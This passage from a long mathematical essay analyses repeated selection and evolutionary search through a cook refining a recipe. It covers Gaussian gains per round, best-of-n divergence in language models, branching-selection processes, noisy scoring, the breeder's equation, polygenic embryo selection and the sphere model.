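The gain per draw is therefore φ(δ) − δ(1 − Φ(δ)). At δ = 0 this is φ(0), the 0.399 found earlier.

For δ = 2, φ(2) is 0.0540 and 1 − Φ(2) is 0.0228, so the expected gain is 0.0085σ per draw. For the cook, a typical change lowers the score by 20 points, with a spread of 10. About one change in 44 is an improvement, and the average improvement is 3.7 points. The total gain still grows in proportion to the number of draws, but at about one forty-seventh of the rate for neutral changes.

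The expected gains from 1,000 draws at δ = 2 look very different from those for neutral changes:

| Rounds × draws per round | Winner replaces parent | Incumbent kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 1.2σ | 1.2σ |
| 10 × 100 | 5.1σ | 5.2σ |
| 100 × 10 | −46σ | 8.1σ |
| 500 × 2 | −718σ | 8.4σ |
| 1,000 × 1 | −2,000σ | 8.5σ |

The large losses are unrealistic, because a terrible recipe would no longer get worse with every change. The best round size under replacement is now about 70 draws instead of two or three, and gains 5.4σ.

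The advantage of many rounds over one large round also shrinks quickly as δ rises, even with an incumbent. At δ = 0, single draws gain 123 times as much as one round of 1,000. The ratio falls to 37 at δ = 1 and 7 at δ = 2. At δ = 3, single draws gain 0.38σ and one large round 0.28σ. By δ = 4 there is almost no difference, because 1,000 draws will probably contain at most one improvement, leaving no later gains to add to it. Repeated rounds therefore have a large advantage only when the budget is large enough to find many improvements.

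The cost of even a small gain rises very steeply with δ. A search that makes single draws and keeps its incumbent needs the following number of draws, on average, for each σ of progress:

| Average loss per change | Draws per σ gained |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 |
| 1σ | 12 |
| 2σ | 118 |
| 3σ | 2,600 |
| 4σ | 140,000 |

A small reduction in the harm done by each change can therefore be worth more than a much larger budget. If a better source of variations lowered δ from 3 to 2 without reducing the spread, each draw would gain about 22 times as much. Adding more draws per round never raises the gain per draw when the search keeps its incumbent.

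Harmful changes do, however, increase the speedup from parallel draws. At δ = 2, a round of ten contains an improvement about one time in five, and two or more improvements only about one time in 50. Waiting for the whole round rarely loses anything, because there is seldom an early improvement that later draws could have built on. Ten ovens are then 9.5 times as fast as one, compared with 3.9 times for neutral changes. A hundred ovens are 61 times as fast.

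This is a reason to use small rounds while progress is easy and larger ones when it becomes hard. *TurboEvolve* (2026) follows such a policy for programs written by language models. It balances the expected benefit of extra candidates against the resources needed to generate and run them, and draws more when the search stalls. According to the paper, a larger round can help the search leave a region with no better programs nearby. The line model has no such regions but supports the same policy, because extra parallel draws are less redundant when improvements are rare.

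A searcher can benefit from this without knowing δ in advance. Lässig and Sudholt (2011), in *Adaptive Population Models for Offspring Populations and Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms*, analyse two schemes that adjust the number of parallel candidates each round without knowledge of the problem. They prove that both schemes come close to the best possible saving in time. The total number of draws stays within a constant factor of a standard upper bound on the number the search would need anyway.

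### Keeping several survivors

Keeping several good candidates and making changes to all of them can slow a search when most changes do harm. Lengler and Ravi (2026) calculate by how much in *Runtime Analysis of the (μ+1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model*. Their search keeps μ survivors. At each step, it picks one at random, makes one changed copy, and discards the worst of the μ + 1 candidates.

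Lengler and Ravi's central assumption, which the line model shares, is *translation invariance*: the difference between a new candidate's score and its parent's has the same distribution however good the parent is. They credit their model to Esteban Real, who suggested it after working on machine-learning problems such as hyperparameter tuning, which means choosing the settings that govern how a model trains. Each draw there is a costly training run, so people usually stop long before they reach the best settings. Real proposed that progress before they stop is slow but steady, and that a change has a Gaussian effect with a negative mean.

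With one survivor, the growth per draw is exactly φ(δ) − δ(1 − Φ(δ)), as above. With more survivors, it is lower. Lengler and Ravi prove that with μ survivors, for μ up to e^δ, growth per draw is roughly (log μ)/μ times the rate for one survivor. Their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of order log log μ, which grows very slowly. Beyond e^δ, the logarithmic factor stops growing, so the rate falls roughly like 1/μ.

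The 1/μ is easy to explain, because the search picks the best survivor only once in μ steps. The logarithm comes from the other survivors, which also produce new records:

1. Near δ, the Gaussian tail falls almost exponentially. A change is about i times as likely to reach a score that is (log i)/δ spreads lower.
2. Candidates therefore accumulate below the leader in a regular pattern, and the i-th best survivor sits about (log i)/δ spreads behind it.
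3. From that position, a survivor is about 1/i times as likely as the leader to produce a new record.
4. Adding up all the survivors gives 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/μ, which is close to log μ, and the search picks each of them with probability 1/μ.

By this reasoning, when there are ten survivors, the leader is the parent of only about a third of the new records, and the lower-ranked survivors are the parents of the rest. Even so, a draw from the leader gains more on average than a draw from any other survivor.

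To turn this intuition into a proof, Lengler and Ravi bound the growth of the real search using two searches that are simple enough to analyse. One grows at least as fast as the real search because it lifts any survivor that falls too far behind, keeping the whole group within (log μ)/δ spreads of the leader. The other grows at most as fast because it holds the leader in place until the other survivors have caught up.

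The proof establishes how growth scales, but the bounds give little information about small groups because their constants are loose, with a factor of 330 in the upper bound and 770 in the lower. In simulations with δ between 2.5 and 20 and up to 1,024 survivors, keeping one survivor was best in every case. Growth with μ survivors closely followed (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/μ)/μ times the rate for a single survivor. That formula gives 75% of the single-survivor rate for two survivors, 29% for ten and 5% for 100.

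These simulations test the mathematics of the model, not whether real tuning behaves this way. The larger values of δ also require far more draws than a tuner could make. At δ = 5, a single survivor needs about 19 million draws to gain one spread, so Lengler and Ravi had to program their simulation to skip to the next accepted candidate. At δ = 2.5, it needs about 500 draws, which is more plausible for a real project, but e^δ is then only 12.

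Real's full model also includes a Gaussian measurement error in each score, and Lengler and Ravi have no proof for that case. Real found in experiments that growth was fastest with an intermediate number of survivors. Lengler and Ravi saw the same pattern in their simulations at δ = 5, and the best number of survivors rose with the size of the error. When the errors had twice the spread of the changes, growth with few survivors was several orders of magnitude slower than without errors, but growth with more survivors slowed much less. It is still unknown whether this optimum persists in the long run or appears only in runs of limited length, and nobody has derived a formula for it.

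## What the same gain would cost in a single round

In the line model, ten rounds of ten recipes gain 15.4σ on average, and the best of 100 recipes in one round gains 2.5σ. A cook who insisted on a single round could still catch up by writing more recipes. Let K be the number needed. If each small round gains √(2 ln k) spreads and the large one gains √(2 ln K), the two plans are equal when

R√(2 ln k) = √(2 ln K).

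Squaring both sides gives ln K = R² ln k, so

K = k^(R²).

For ten rounds of ten, K is 10^100.

The true number is far smaller, because √(2 ln k) overstates the gain from a round of ten by 39%. The required ln K grows roughly with the square of the gain, so this error nearly doubles the exponent of K. With the exact c_10, the single round has to gain 15.4σ instead of 21.5σ. About one Gaussian draw in 10^53 exceeds 15.4σ, and the expected maximum of about 6 × 10^52 draws is 15.4σ.

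| Rounds of ten | Expected gain | k^(R²) | Single sample with the same expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54σ | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.08σ | 10^4 | 570 |
| 3 | 4.62σ | 10^9 | 300,000 |
| 5 | 7.69σ | 10^25 | 8 × 10^13 |
| 10 | 15.4σ | 10^100 | 6 × 10^52 |

The simple rule badly misestimates K, but it is roughly right about how K grows with the number of rounds. Going from five rounds to ten multiplies the exponent by 3.8, close to the rule's predicted factor of four.

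The last row shouldn't be taken literally for any real search. It relies on the Gaussian formula holding more than 15 standard deviations from the mean, where nobody could check it, and the answer is very sensitive to the shape of the tail. Suppose the chance of exceeding x falls like exp(−x^p). The best of K draws then grows like (ln K)^(1/p), and the same algebra gives K = k^(R^p), with p = 2 for the Gaussian. Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2025), in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*, also simulate selection with p = 1, the Laplace distribution (two exponential curves back to back). In that case K is only k^R, so a single sample of roughly 10^10 would match ten rounds of ten.

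### Two ways of counting bits

Choosing one candidate out of k takes log₂ k bits of selection. The cook picks one of ten candidates each round, which is 3.3 bits per round and 33 bits over ten rounds. One random change to the starting recipe would do as well as the final winner only once in 10^53 attempts. Getting the same result in a single round would therefore take log₂ 10^53, or about 176 bits, compared with the cook's 33.

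The two counts do agree if no round adds new variation. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train a language model to imitate the winners of its own best-of-N, so that a single answer from the trained model is about as good as the best of N from the original. They can then repeat the process with the trained model. If the imitation is perfect, every candidate in the second round is the best of N original answers, so the second winner is the best of N². The winner after M rounds is the best of N^M. Ten rounds of best-of-10 would therefore give the best of 10^10, which is about 33 bits, and an expected gain of 6.4σ.

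The cook makes the same number of choices and gains 15.4σ, because the random changes restore the full spread σ every time, centred on the latest winner. In repeated imitation, the candidates become more alike, and their spread falls to 0.59σ after a single round of ten.

The height of the Gaussian curve also explains why the rarity rises so quickly. At a distance of x spreads from the mean, the height is proportional to exp(−x²/2). After i rounds the winner is on average at x = i c_k, so the exponent has reached i²c_k²/2. Round i alone contributes

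(i² − (i − 1)²) c_k²/2 = (2i − 1) c_k²/2.

The rounds therefore contribute in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7 and so on, and the first R odd numbers add up to R². For k = 10, the first round contributes 1.7 bits and all ten rounds together contribute 171 bits. The remaining 5 bits come from the slower-changing factor in the tail formula.

The tenth round alone adds about 33 bits of rarity, as many as the cook selects in all ten rounds. Choosing the tenth winner is no harder than choosing the first. All ten candidates in that round are variations on the ninth winner, so they are already extremely rare by the standards of the first round.

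### Rarity depends on the baseline

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed rarity as a general measure of how strongly a process pushes towards its goals, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The measure needs an order of preference among the outcomes and a probability for each outcome when nothing is optimizing. The steps are:

1. Find every outcome at least as good as the one achieved.
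2. Add up their probabilities without optimization.
3. Take log₂ of one over the total.

A recipe scores ten bits if a single random change to the starting recipe has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching or beating it. By this measure, the cook's average winner scores 4.0 bits after one round and 176 after ten.

The measure leaves out effort, so ten rounds of ten and a single round of 6 × 10^52 get almost the same number of bits, although the first needs only 100 tastings. A commenter on the post objected that it leaves out both the number of trials and how many of them had to happen one after another. Another thought that finding the highest of many peaks should count for more than climbing a single hill, even if the two results are equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that this would measure effort, which he wasn't trying to do. He added that how hard a search is depends on the searcher, since a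 problem that stumps one method may be trivial for another.

The baseline is a bigger problem for the cook's figure of 176 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates Yudkowsky's measure with an explicit default distribution, the outcomes expected if the optimizer doesn't act. One commenter on it argues that finding the right default is essentially the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same taco can represent very different amounts of optimization.

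Repeated selection has two natural defaults. One is a single random change, which gives 176 bits. The other is ten random changes in a row with no selection, because the final recipe has gone through ten changes. Their variances add, so ten unselected changes have a spread of √10 σ, or 3.2σ. A gain of 15.4σ is then only 4.9 spreads above the mean, which happens about once in 1.8 million tries, or 21 bits.

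Against this second default, the average winner is √R c_k spreads out, and its rarity grows in proportion to R instead of R². So K is astronomically large because we are comparing a recipe that has changed ten times with recipes that have changed once.

### Divergence from the original distribution

Research on language models usually uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* to measure how far selection has moved the whole distribution of answers. It is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one. Natural logarithms give an answer in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

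For best-of-n with continuous scores, the divergence has a simple formula whatever the shape of the distribution:

1. Replace each score by its quantile u, the share of ordinary draws that score lower. For an ordinary draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. The best of n draws stays below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's density is therefore n uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for an ordinary draw.
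3. The divergence is the winner's average value of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹), which is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The average of ln u for the winner is −1/n.

The KL divergence of the winner's distribution from that of an ordinary draw is ln n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of candidates. For ten candidates, this is 1.40 nats, or 2.0 bits, compared with the 3.3 bits of selection needed to name the winner. The divergence is smaller because a mediocre candidate sometimes wins when the others are weak, so the two distributions still overlap heavily. The difference between the two measures is (n − 1)/n nats, which is always less than one nat.

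Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula, which many papers used as an exact result for language models, is only an upper bound when the number of possible answers is finite. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. At most, best-of-n always returns the good answer, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or one bit, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each answer is so unlikely that the n draws almost never contain a repeat. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the upper bound to a wider class of models and gave conditions under which the formula is exact.

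Over several rounds, the divergence depends on the baseline, as rarity does. Each selected change diverges from an unselected change by 2.0 bits. Because the changes are independent, a lineage of ten selected changes diverges from a lineage of ten unselected changes by 20 bits. The final score diverges from the score of a single random change by about 172 bits.

| Count | One round of ten | Ten rounds, compared with one change | Ten rounds, compared with ten unselected changes |
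|---|---|---|---|
| Bits of selection | 3.3 | 33 | 33 |
| Rarity of the average winner | 4.0 | 176 | 21 |
| Divergence | 2.0 | 172 | 20 |

Rarity and divergence both measure distance from a baseline, but bits of selection don't depend on one because they count the judge's choices.

Ten re-centred rounds use few draws, but they move just as far from the original distribution as selecting from one enormous sample would. Mroueh shows that when scores have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, a method whose results diverge from the original distribution by D nats can raise the average score by at most σ√(2D). A gain of 15.4σ therefore requires at least 118 nats, or 171 bits, whatever method produces it, because the limit depends on the tail of the original scores. Developers care about this divergence because a small one is a sign that a model has kept most of its original abilities.

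### A hundred changes spent three ways

Repeated selection combines two advantages over a single round. Changes accumulate in the recipe, and the cook selects among recipes along the way. Suppose the cook makes 100 random changes in total, each with a spread of σ, and can arrange them in any of three ways:

| Plan | Tastings | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 recipes with one change each | 100 | 2.5σ |
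| Ten recipes with ten changes each, and no tasting until the end | 10 | 4.9σ |
| Ten rounds of ten, with selection after every change | 100 | 15.4σ |

Accumulating changes without selecting after each one almost doubles the gain, even though the second plan ends with only a tenth as many candidates. Each of its recipes has a spread of √10 σ, and the best of ten gains 1.54 times that. The spread grows only as the square root of the number of changes because good and bad changes largely cancel within each recipe. Selecting after every change removes most of this cancelling and multiplies the gain by another √10.

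More tasting at the end can't make up for this. If the cook made 100 recipes with ten unselected changes each, using 1,000 changes and 100 tastings, the best recipe would gain 7.9σ.

To reduce the number of tastings, the cook can make m changes between them. Each round then has a spread of √m σ, but there are only R/m rounds, so the total gain is R c_k σ/√m. Tasting after every second change gives five rounds and a total gain of 10.9σ, which is 71% of the gain from tasting after every change, with half the tastings.

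All these comparisons hold the size of a change fixed. The line model's slope is endless, so a cook could also make larger changes. With changes 6.1 times as large, the best of 100 recipes in one round would also gain 15.4σ, as much as the best of 6 × 10^52 recipes with changes of the original size. The case for many small steps therefore depends on large random changes usually doing more damage than small ones, which the line model leaves out.

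### The ceiling for a full family tree

The cook throws away nine recipes in every round, and one of them might have had better descendants than the winner. To find out how much improvement the cook could be missing, suppose the cook keeps every recipe. Each recipe gets k variations, each variation gets k of its own, and so on for R rounds. The last generation contains k^R recipes. Each is the result of R random changes, and the sum of those changes has a spread of √R σ.

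Many of these recipes share ancestors, so their scores are correlated. But the upper bound on the expected maximum holds for correlated candidates as well. With k^R candidates of spread √R σ, the expected best is at most

√R σ × √(2 ln k^R) = R σ√(2 ln k).

No way of choosing survivors can beat this limit on average, because every search that makes at most k variations of each recipe explores only part of the tree. For k = 10, the limit is 2.15σ a round. The cook, who keeps only the best variation, gains 1.54σ a round, or 72% of the limit.

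One factor of R in the exponent of k^(R²) comes from the number of descendants in the tree, k^R, and the other comes from the variance of their scores, which is R times the variance of a single change.

A large enough tree approaches the ceiling despite the correlations. Arguin (2016), in *Extrema of log-correlated random variables*, compares a binary tree, where every candidate has two offspring, with the same number of independent draws of the same spread. To leading order, the expected maximum is the same. Shared ancestry matters little because most pairs of descendants separated early. If every candidate has ten offspring, 90% of pairs in the last generation share no changes.

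The correlations do affect the next term. For a tree with k offspring per candidate, *Extrema of the two-dimensional Discrete Gaussian Free Field* (2017) gives the expected maximum, in units of σ, as

R√(2 ln k) − 3 ln R/(2√(2 ln k)),

up to an error that stays bounded as R grows. For independent draws, the 3 would be a 1.

The larger correction comes from the scores of the leader's ancestors. In a few lucky trees, an exceptionally good early ancestor has a huge number of high-scoring descendants, which raises the average number of high scorers without raising the typical maximum. In a typical tree, the leader's ancestors must all have stayed near or below the ceiling for their own round. Only about one in R random paths with the right end point does this. A typical tree therefore reaches a given level only if the average number of descendants above it is around R instead of 1, which lowers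 the maximum by a further ln R/√(2 ln k).

For the cook's ten rounds, the correction is about 1.6σ, compared with a ceiling of 21.5σ. The tree's last generation would contain ten billion recipes.

### Keeping N survivors

A compromise is to keep the best N candidates in every round instead of one or all of them. Brunet and Derrida studied such a process in 1997 and simulated it with up to 10^16 survivors. They found that the gain per round approaches its ceiling slowly as N grows, with a gap proportional to 1/(ln N)².

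Bérard and Gouéré (2008), in *Brunet-Derrida behavior of branching-selection particle systems on the line*, proved this for a similar process. Each of N candidates produces two offspring by independent random changes, and the best N of the 2N offspring survive. The whole group then advances at a steady long-run speed. With Gaussian changes, the ceiling is √(2 ln 2) σ, or 1.18σ a round, and for large N the gap below it is approximately

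(π²/2) √(2 ln 2) σ/(ln N)² ≈ 5.8σ/(ln N)².

Squaring the number of survivors only cuts the gap to a quarter. The formula gives 0.12σ for a thousand survivors and 0.03σ for a million.

The form of the gap follows from asking how long a family can keep up with a moving barrier:

1. Let a barrier rise by slightly less than the ceiling in each round, with a shortfall of ε, and remove every candidate that falls below it.
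2. Gantert, Hu and Shi had shown that one candidate's descendants survive forever with a probability of about exp(−√(χ/ε)), where χ is the constant in front of 1/(ln N)² in the gap.
3. Among N candidates, at least one family is likely to survive if N times this probability is around 1, so that ln N = √(χ/ε).
4. Solving for ε gives χ/(ln N)².

Bérard and Gouéré make this rigorous by comparing the real process with N independent family trees that have such a barrier.

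The proof requires light tails. The chance of a large change, upwards or downwards, must fall at least exponentially with its size, which excludes power-law jumps. Changes must also meet a third condition, which Gaussian changes satisfy. *An example of Brunet-Derrida behavior for a branching-selection particle system on Z* (Bérard, 2008) shows what can happen without it. Each offspring in that model moves up one step with probability p and otherwise stays put. The gap is of order 1/(ln N)² if p is below one half, of order 1/N at exactly one half, and exponentially small in N above one half. With two offspring and p above one half, a family can contain a line that moves up in every round forever, so even a modest number of survivors almost always includes a candidate making the greatest possible progress.

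The original theorem covers only two offspring per survivor, but according to Talyigás and colleagues, Bastien Mallein later extended it to general numbers of offspring.

The formula estimates the gap poorly at practical values of N. *Branching random walk with selection at critical rate* (Mallein, 2019) gives Brunet and Derrida's conjecture for the next correction, whose size relative to the main term is about 6 ln ln N/ln N. For a million survivors this ratio is 1.1, so the conjectured correction is about as large as the main term. The process also takes around (ln N)³ rounds to show its typical behaviour, which is about 330 rounds for a thousand survivors, far more than the cook's ten.

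A cleverer search can't do much better than keeping the top N, at least for steps of 0 or 1. Pemantle (2009), in *Search cost for a nearly optimal path in a binary tree*, considers every method of exploring a binary tree, including those that return to abandoned branches. For p below one half, finding a line of n steps that comes within ε per step of the best takes at least n exp(C/√ε) inspections, for some constant C. With w inspections per step, the gap is therefore at least C²/(ln w)², which shrinks at the same slow rate as in the process with N survivors. The full tree almost certainly contains a better line, but finding it takes too many inspections.

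A search can close the gap completely by keeping more survivors in later rounds. In Mallein's model, the number of survivors in round n grows like exp(a n^(1/3)), where a is a positive constant. The total shortfall from the ceiling then grows only like n^(1/3), so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. With a = 1, round 1,000 would have about 22,000 survivors.

Getting close to the ceiling is worthwhile only if each survivor can have only a few offspring, as with many animals. With a thousand survivors and two offspring each, a round takes 2,000 draws and gains less than 1.18σ. If all 2,000 draws were variations on the single best candidate, the gain would be 3.4σ. In the line model, keeping one survivor gives the most gain per draw, and a cook can write as many variations on one recipe as she likes.

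## Noise, curvature and limited variation

The line model's second and third premises are that the winner's score carries over in full and that the spread stays constant. Real searches rarely meet either premise exactly. Scoring errors make the line less steep but keep it straight. A nearby optimum bends the line, and a shortage of useful variation can bend it too, although maize breeders have sustained a nearly steady gain for over a century.

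### Luck in the winner's score

Suppose the panel's scores contain independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ_ε, and let θ = σ_ε/σ be the ratio of this noise to the real spread. The highest measured score then owes something to quality and something to luck. The expected real gain in a round follows in four steps:

1. Variances add, so the measured scores have a spread of √(σ² + σ_ε²), or σ√(1 + θ²).
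2. The winner's measured score is therefore on average c_k σ√(1 + θ²) above its parent's real score.
3. On average, only a share σ²/(σ² + σ_ε²) = 1/(1 + θ²) of any measured difference is real.
4. Multiplying the last two results gives an expected real gain of σc_k/√(1 + θ²).

Arnold gives the same formula for the noisy line model. If the panel's errors are as large as the real differences between recipes, θ = 1, and the best of ten variations appears 21.8 points better than its parent but is really 10.9 points better.

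The next ten variations start from the winner's real quality, so the luck in its score doesn't carry over. This happens in every round, so the expected total gain, Rσc_k/√(1 + θ²), is still proportional to the number of rounds. For the cook, ten rounds now add 109 points instead of 154, and the best of 100 recipes in a single round gains 18 points instead of 25. Noise reduces both gains by 29%, so the ten rounds still gain about six times as much as the single round.

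Noise does more damage when the search keeps an incumbent without scoring it again. The winner of a round of ten has a recorded score that averages 10.9 points too high, so a single new variation beats that score only about 22% of the time. It would beat the incumbent's true score half the time.

In the line model, extra tastings are better used for more rounds than for tasting each recipe several times and averaging out the noise. Doubling the tastings per recipe halves the error variance, which raises the gain per round by at most 41%, while using the extra tastings for a second round doubles the total gain. Repeat tastings make sense only when rounds are expensive or slow.

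Larger changes also help because they increase the real differences while the errors stay the same. If the cook doubled the spread of the changes from 10 points to 20, the gain per round would more than double, from 10.9 points to 27.5.

Noise also weakens the case for keeping only the winner. Arnold explains that when several survivors each produce variations, the new candidates differ partly because their parents differ. This increases the real spread without adding noise. Blending the survivors into one recipe doesn't have this benefit in the line model, because all the variations then start from the same point and θ is unchanged.

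### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders use the same formula in a different notation. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) gives the *breeder's equation* as response = heritability × selection differential. The *response* is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. The *selection differential* is how far the selected parents' average exceeds the average of their generation. *Heritability*, h², is the share of the trait's variance that comes from genetic effects parents reliably pass on.

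The selection differential is the *selection intensity*, i, multiplied by the spread of the trait, σ_P. The equation then becomes

response = i × h² × σ_P.

When the breeder selects the best of k, i is c_k. If the inherited part of the trait has spread σ and everything else has spread θσ, then h² = 1/(1 + θ²) and σ_P = σ√(1 + θ²). Substituting these gives σc_k/√(1 + θ²) again.

The breeder's equation treats measurement errors and real but uninherited advantages in the same way. A cow that gives a lot of milk because she had good pasture is like a biscuit that scored well because the tasters were hungry, since her calves won't inherit the pasture. The equation assumes that the breeder selects both parents. If the breeder selects only the mothers, the response is half as large.

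### Selecting among embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos. Clinics can now estimate each embryo's genetic tendency towards traits such as height with a *polygenic score*, which adds up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, calculated how much a couple could expect to gain by choosing the embryo with the highest score.

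Their best score for IQ explained 4.3% of the variance in a group of 919 young Greek men. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.043 ≈ 3.1 points across the population. Embryos of the same couple share half the variance, so their scores have a correlation of ρ = ½. This reduces the spread by a factor of √(1 − ρ), to 2.2 points. The best of n embryos therefore beats the average embryo by about 2.2 c_n points. A score this weak is equivalent to a measurement whose errors are 4.7 times as large as the real differences.

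Karavani and colleagues simulated embryos from real adult genomes and found gains of about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten. They estimate that 1,000 embryos would give only 1.7 times the gain from ten, using a simplified formula in which the gain is proportional to √(ln n). The exact c_k gives a ratio of 2.1, which is still a small increase for 100 times as many embryos. A better polygenic score would help more. Doubling the variance it explains would raise the gain by 41%, and matching that with the current score would take more than 40 embryos instead of ten.

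Other estimates for ten embryos vary mainly with the assumed accuracy of the score. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (Branwen, 2016) finds a gain of about three points with the best score available in 2016. The upper limit is nine points, for a score that captures everything common genetic variants can explain, which Branwen puts at 33% of the variance. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by a critic of the technology, estimates at most six points.

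In *iterated embryo selection*, nobody would be born between rounds. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* lists four steps:

1. Sequence the embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm.
3. Cross the new eggs and sperm to make another set of embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have accumulated.

The second step would take six months or less, compared with decades for a human generation. According to *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014), a single round of selection may have a significant but probably not drastic effect over 50 years, while eggs and sperm made from stem cells could enable very large changes. Branwen expects a gain of many standard deviations after perhaps a dozen rounds.

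The straight line gives similar figures. The table applies c_k to two levels of accuracy, in IQ points. It assumes that both parents are selected in every round, each from its own set of ten embryos.

| Variance explained by the score | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Ten rounds of best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 3.4 | 5.5 | 34 |
| 33% | 9.4 | 15 | 94 |

The last column depends on the score staying equally accurate and the embryos staying equally varied through ten rounds. Nobody has tested this in humans. The largest number, 94 points, is more than six standard deviations above the starting average, far outside the range of the people whose data produced the score. Branwen says that the effects of going that far are unclear, and that the method still requires fundamental breakthroughs in growing human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

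Even the single-round gains are averages, and few couples could count on achieving them. Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families, which averaged almost ten adult children each. The child with the highest polygenic score for height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five. The average gain was close to the formula's prediction, but the score does not capture much of what determines any one child's height.

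The highest-scoring embryo may also fail to survive freezing or to implant. When Branwen included these failures for two groups of real IVF patients, the expected gain fell to 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points.

Karavani and colleagues raise two further objections that matter more over many rounds. Polygenic scores partly reflect the home that parents provide, so they predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. The variants also affect other traits. Those associated with higher IQ are associated with higher risks of autism and anorexia, so repeatedly selecting for one trait could build up side effects in others. The paper also discusses ethical concerns about eugenics and unequal access.

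The evidence on single-round screening is still thin. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, describes polygenic screening as experimental and says most of the data on it comes from modelling. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* examined breast cancer risk scores and found that differences between embryos were usually modest. It advises against using such scores on their own in routine care.

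### Close to the best recipe

Searches slow down partly because, as a recipe approaches the best possible one, fewer directions of change improve it. Noise and weak inheritance change the size of the gain per round, but they don't explain the slowdown. The *sphere model* is the simplest description of how improving directions become scarcer. A recipe has N adjustable quantities, and its score falls short of the maximum by d², where d is its distance from the best recipe. All recipes with the same score therefore lie on a sphere around the best one.

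Let s be the standard deviation of the random change in each quantity. Arnold derives the progress per round as follows:

1. Split the change into a part that points straight at the best recipe and a part at right angles to it. The first part has length sz, where z is a standard Gaussian.
2. By Pythagoras, the new squared distance is d² − 2dsz + s²L, where L is the sum of N squared standard Gaussians.
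3. L averages N, and for large N it is nearly the same for every candidate. The new squared distance is therefore close to d² − 2dsz + Ns².
4. Define the *normalised step* as σ* = Ns/d. The new squared distance becomes d²[1 − (2/N)(σ*z − σ*²/2)].
5. The winner is the candidate with the largest z, which is c_k on average. The distance therefore falls by a share (σ*c_k − σ*²/2)/N.

The quantity in brackets is the *normalised gain*. Its first term is the gain in the line model, and its second is the harm from changing many quantities at random, mostly in useless directions. Small steps gain little and large ones do too much harm, so the normalised gain peaks in between, at σ* = c_k, where it equals c_k²/2. If σ* is more than 2c_k, the search moves away from the best recipe on average.

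Since c_k is roughly √(2 ln k), the best possible gain per round grows like ln k, compared with √(2 ln k) in the line model. Increasing the number of draws per round from 10 to 100 multiplies this gain by 2.7, compared with 1.6 in the line model. With more draws, the best one tends to lie in a better direction, which also makes a larger step worthwhile.

The sphere model is closely related to the earlier model in which most changes do harm. The scores in one round have a spread of 2ds, and the average change lowers the score by Ns². The average loss measured in spreads, δ, is therefore σ*/2. This means δ increases with the size of the changes and the number of quantities that change, and decreases with the remaining distance.

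If the search always uses the best step size, the distance falls by the same percentage each round. With 100 quantities and ten draws per round, the distance falls by 1.2% and the shortfall in score by 2.4%. A recipe 50 points below the maximum gains 1.2 points in the first round, but only 0.6 points per round after 29 rounds, when the shortfall is 25 points. The gains shrink even though the search works equally well throughout.

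Many rounds still beat one large round. For 1,000 draws and 100 quantities, with the best step size in every round, the formulas give:

| Rounds × draws per round | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 11% |
| 10 × 100 | 48% |
| 100 × 10 | 91% |
| 200 × 5 | 93% |
| 500 × 2 | 80% |
| 1,000 × 1, incumbent kept | 98% |

The winner replaces its parent in the first five plans, and the best round size among them is five, compared with two or three in the line model. Single draws with an incumbent are again the most efficient. Arnold gives their highest normalised gain as 0.202 per draw, compared with 0.135 for rounds of five.

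### When the step size stays fixed

The results above require the changes to shrink as the search approaches the best recipe. If s stays fixed, the expected fall in distance per round is

sc_k(1 − d₀/d), where d₀ = Ns/(2c_k).

When the search is far from the best recipe, d₀/d is close to zero and each round gains about sc_k, as in the line model. The gain falls to 90% of that at a distance of ten times d₀ and to half at twice d₀, and progress stops at d₀. If the step is ideal at the start and never changes, the search stalls halfway to the best recipe. Steady gains over many rounds may therefore mean only that the search is still far from the best recipe.

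A search that keeps its incumbent doesn't stall completely, but if its step stays fixed, improvements become very rare as it nears the optimum. With single draws and a step that is ideal at the start, 27% of changes are improvements at first. This falls to 11% at half the original distance from the optimum, 0.7% at a quarter, and about one in two million at an eighth.

Searches therefore need a way to shorten their steps without knowing how far they have to go. The engineer Ingo Rechenberg proposed one of the oldest methods, the one-fifth rule, in 1973. It lengthens the steps if more than a fifth of them succeed and shortens them if fewer do. In another method, self-adaptation, each candidate has its own step size, which changes at random and is inherited by its successors. Candidates with good step sizes are more likely to win, so selection tunes the step size along with the recipe.

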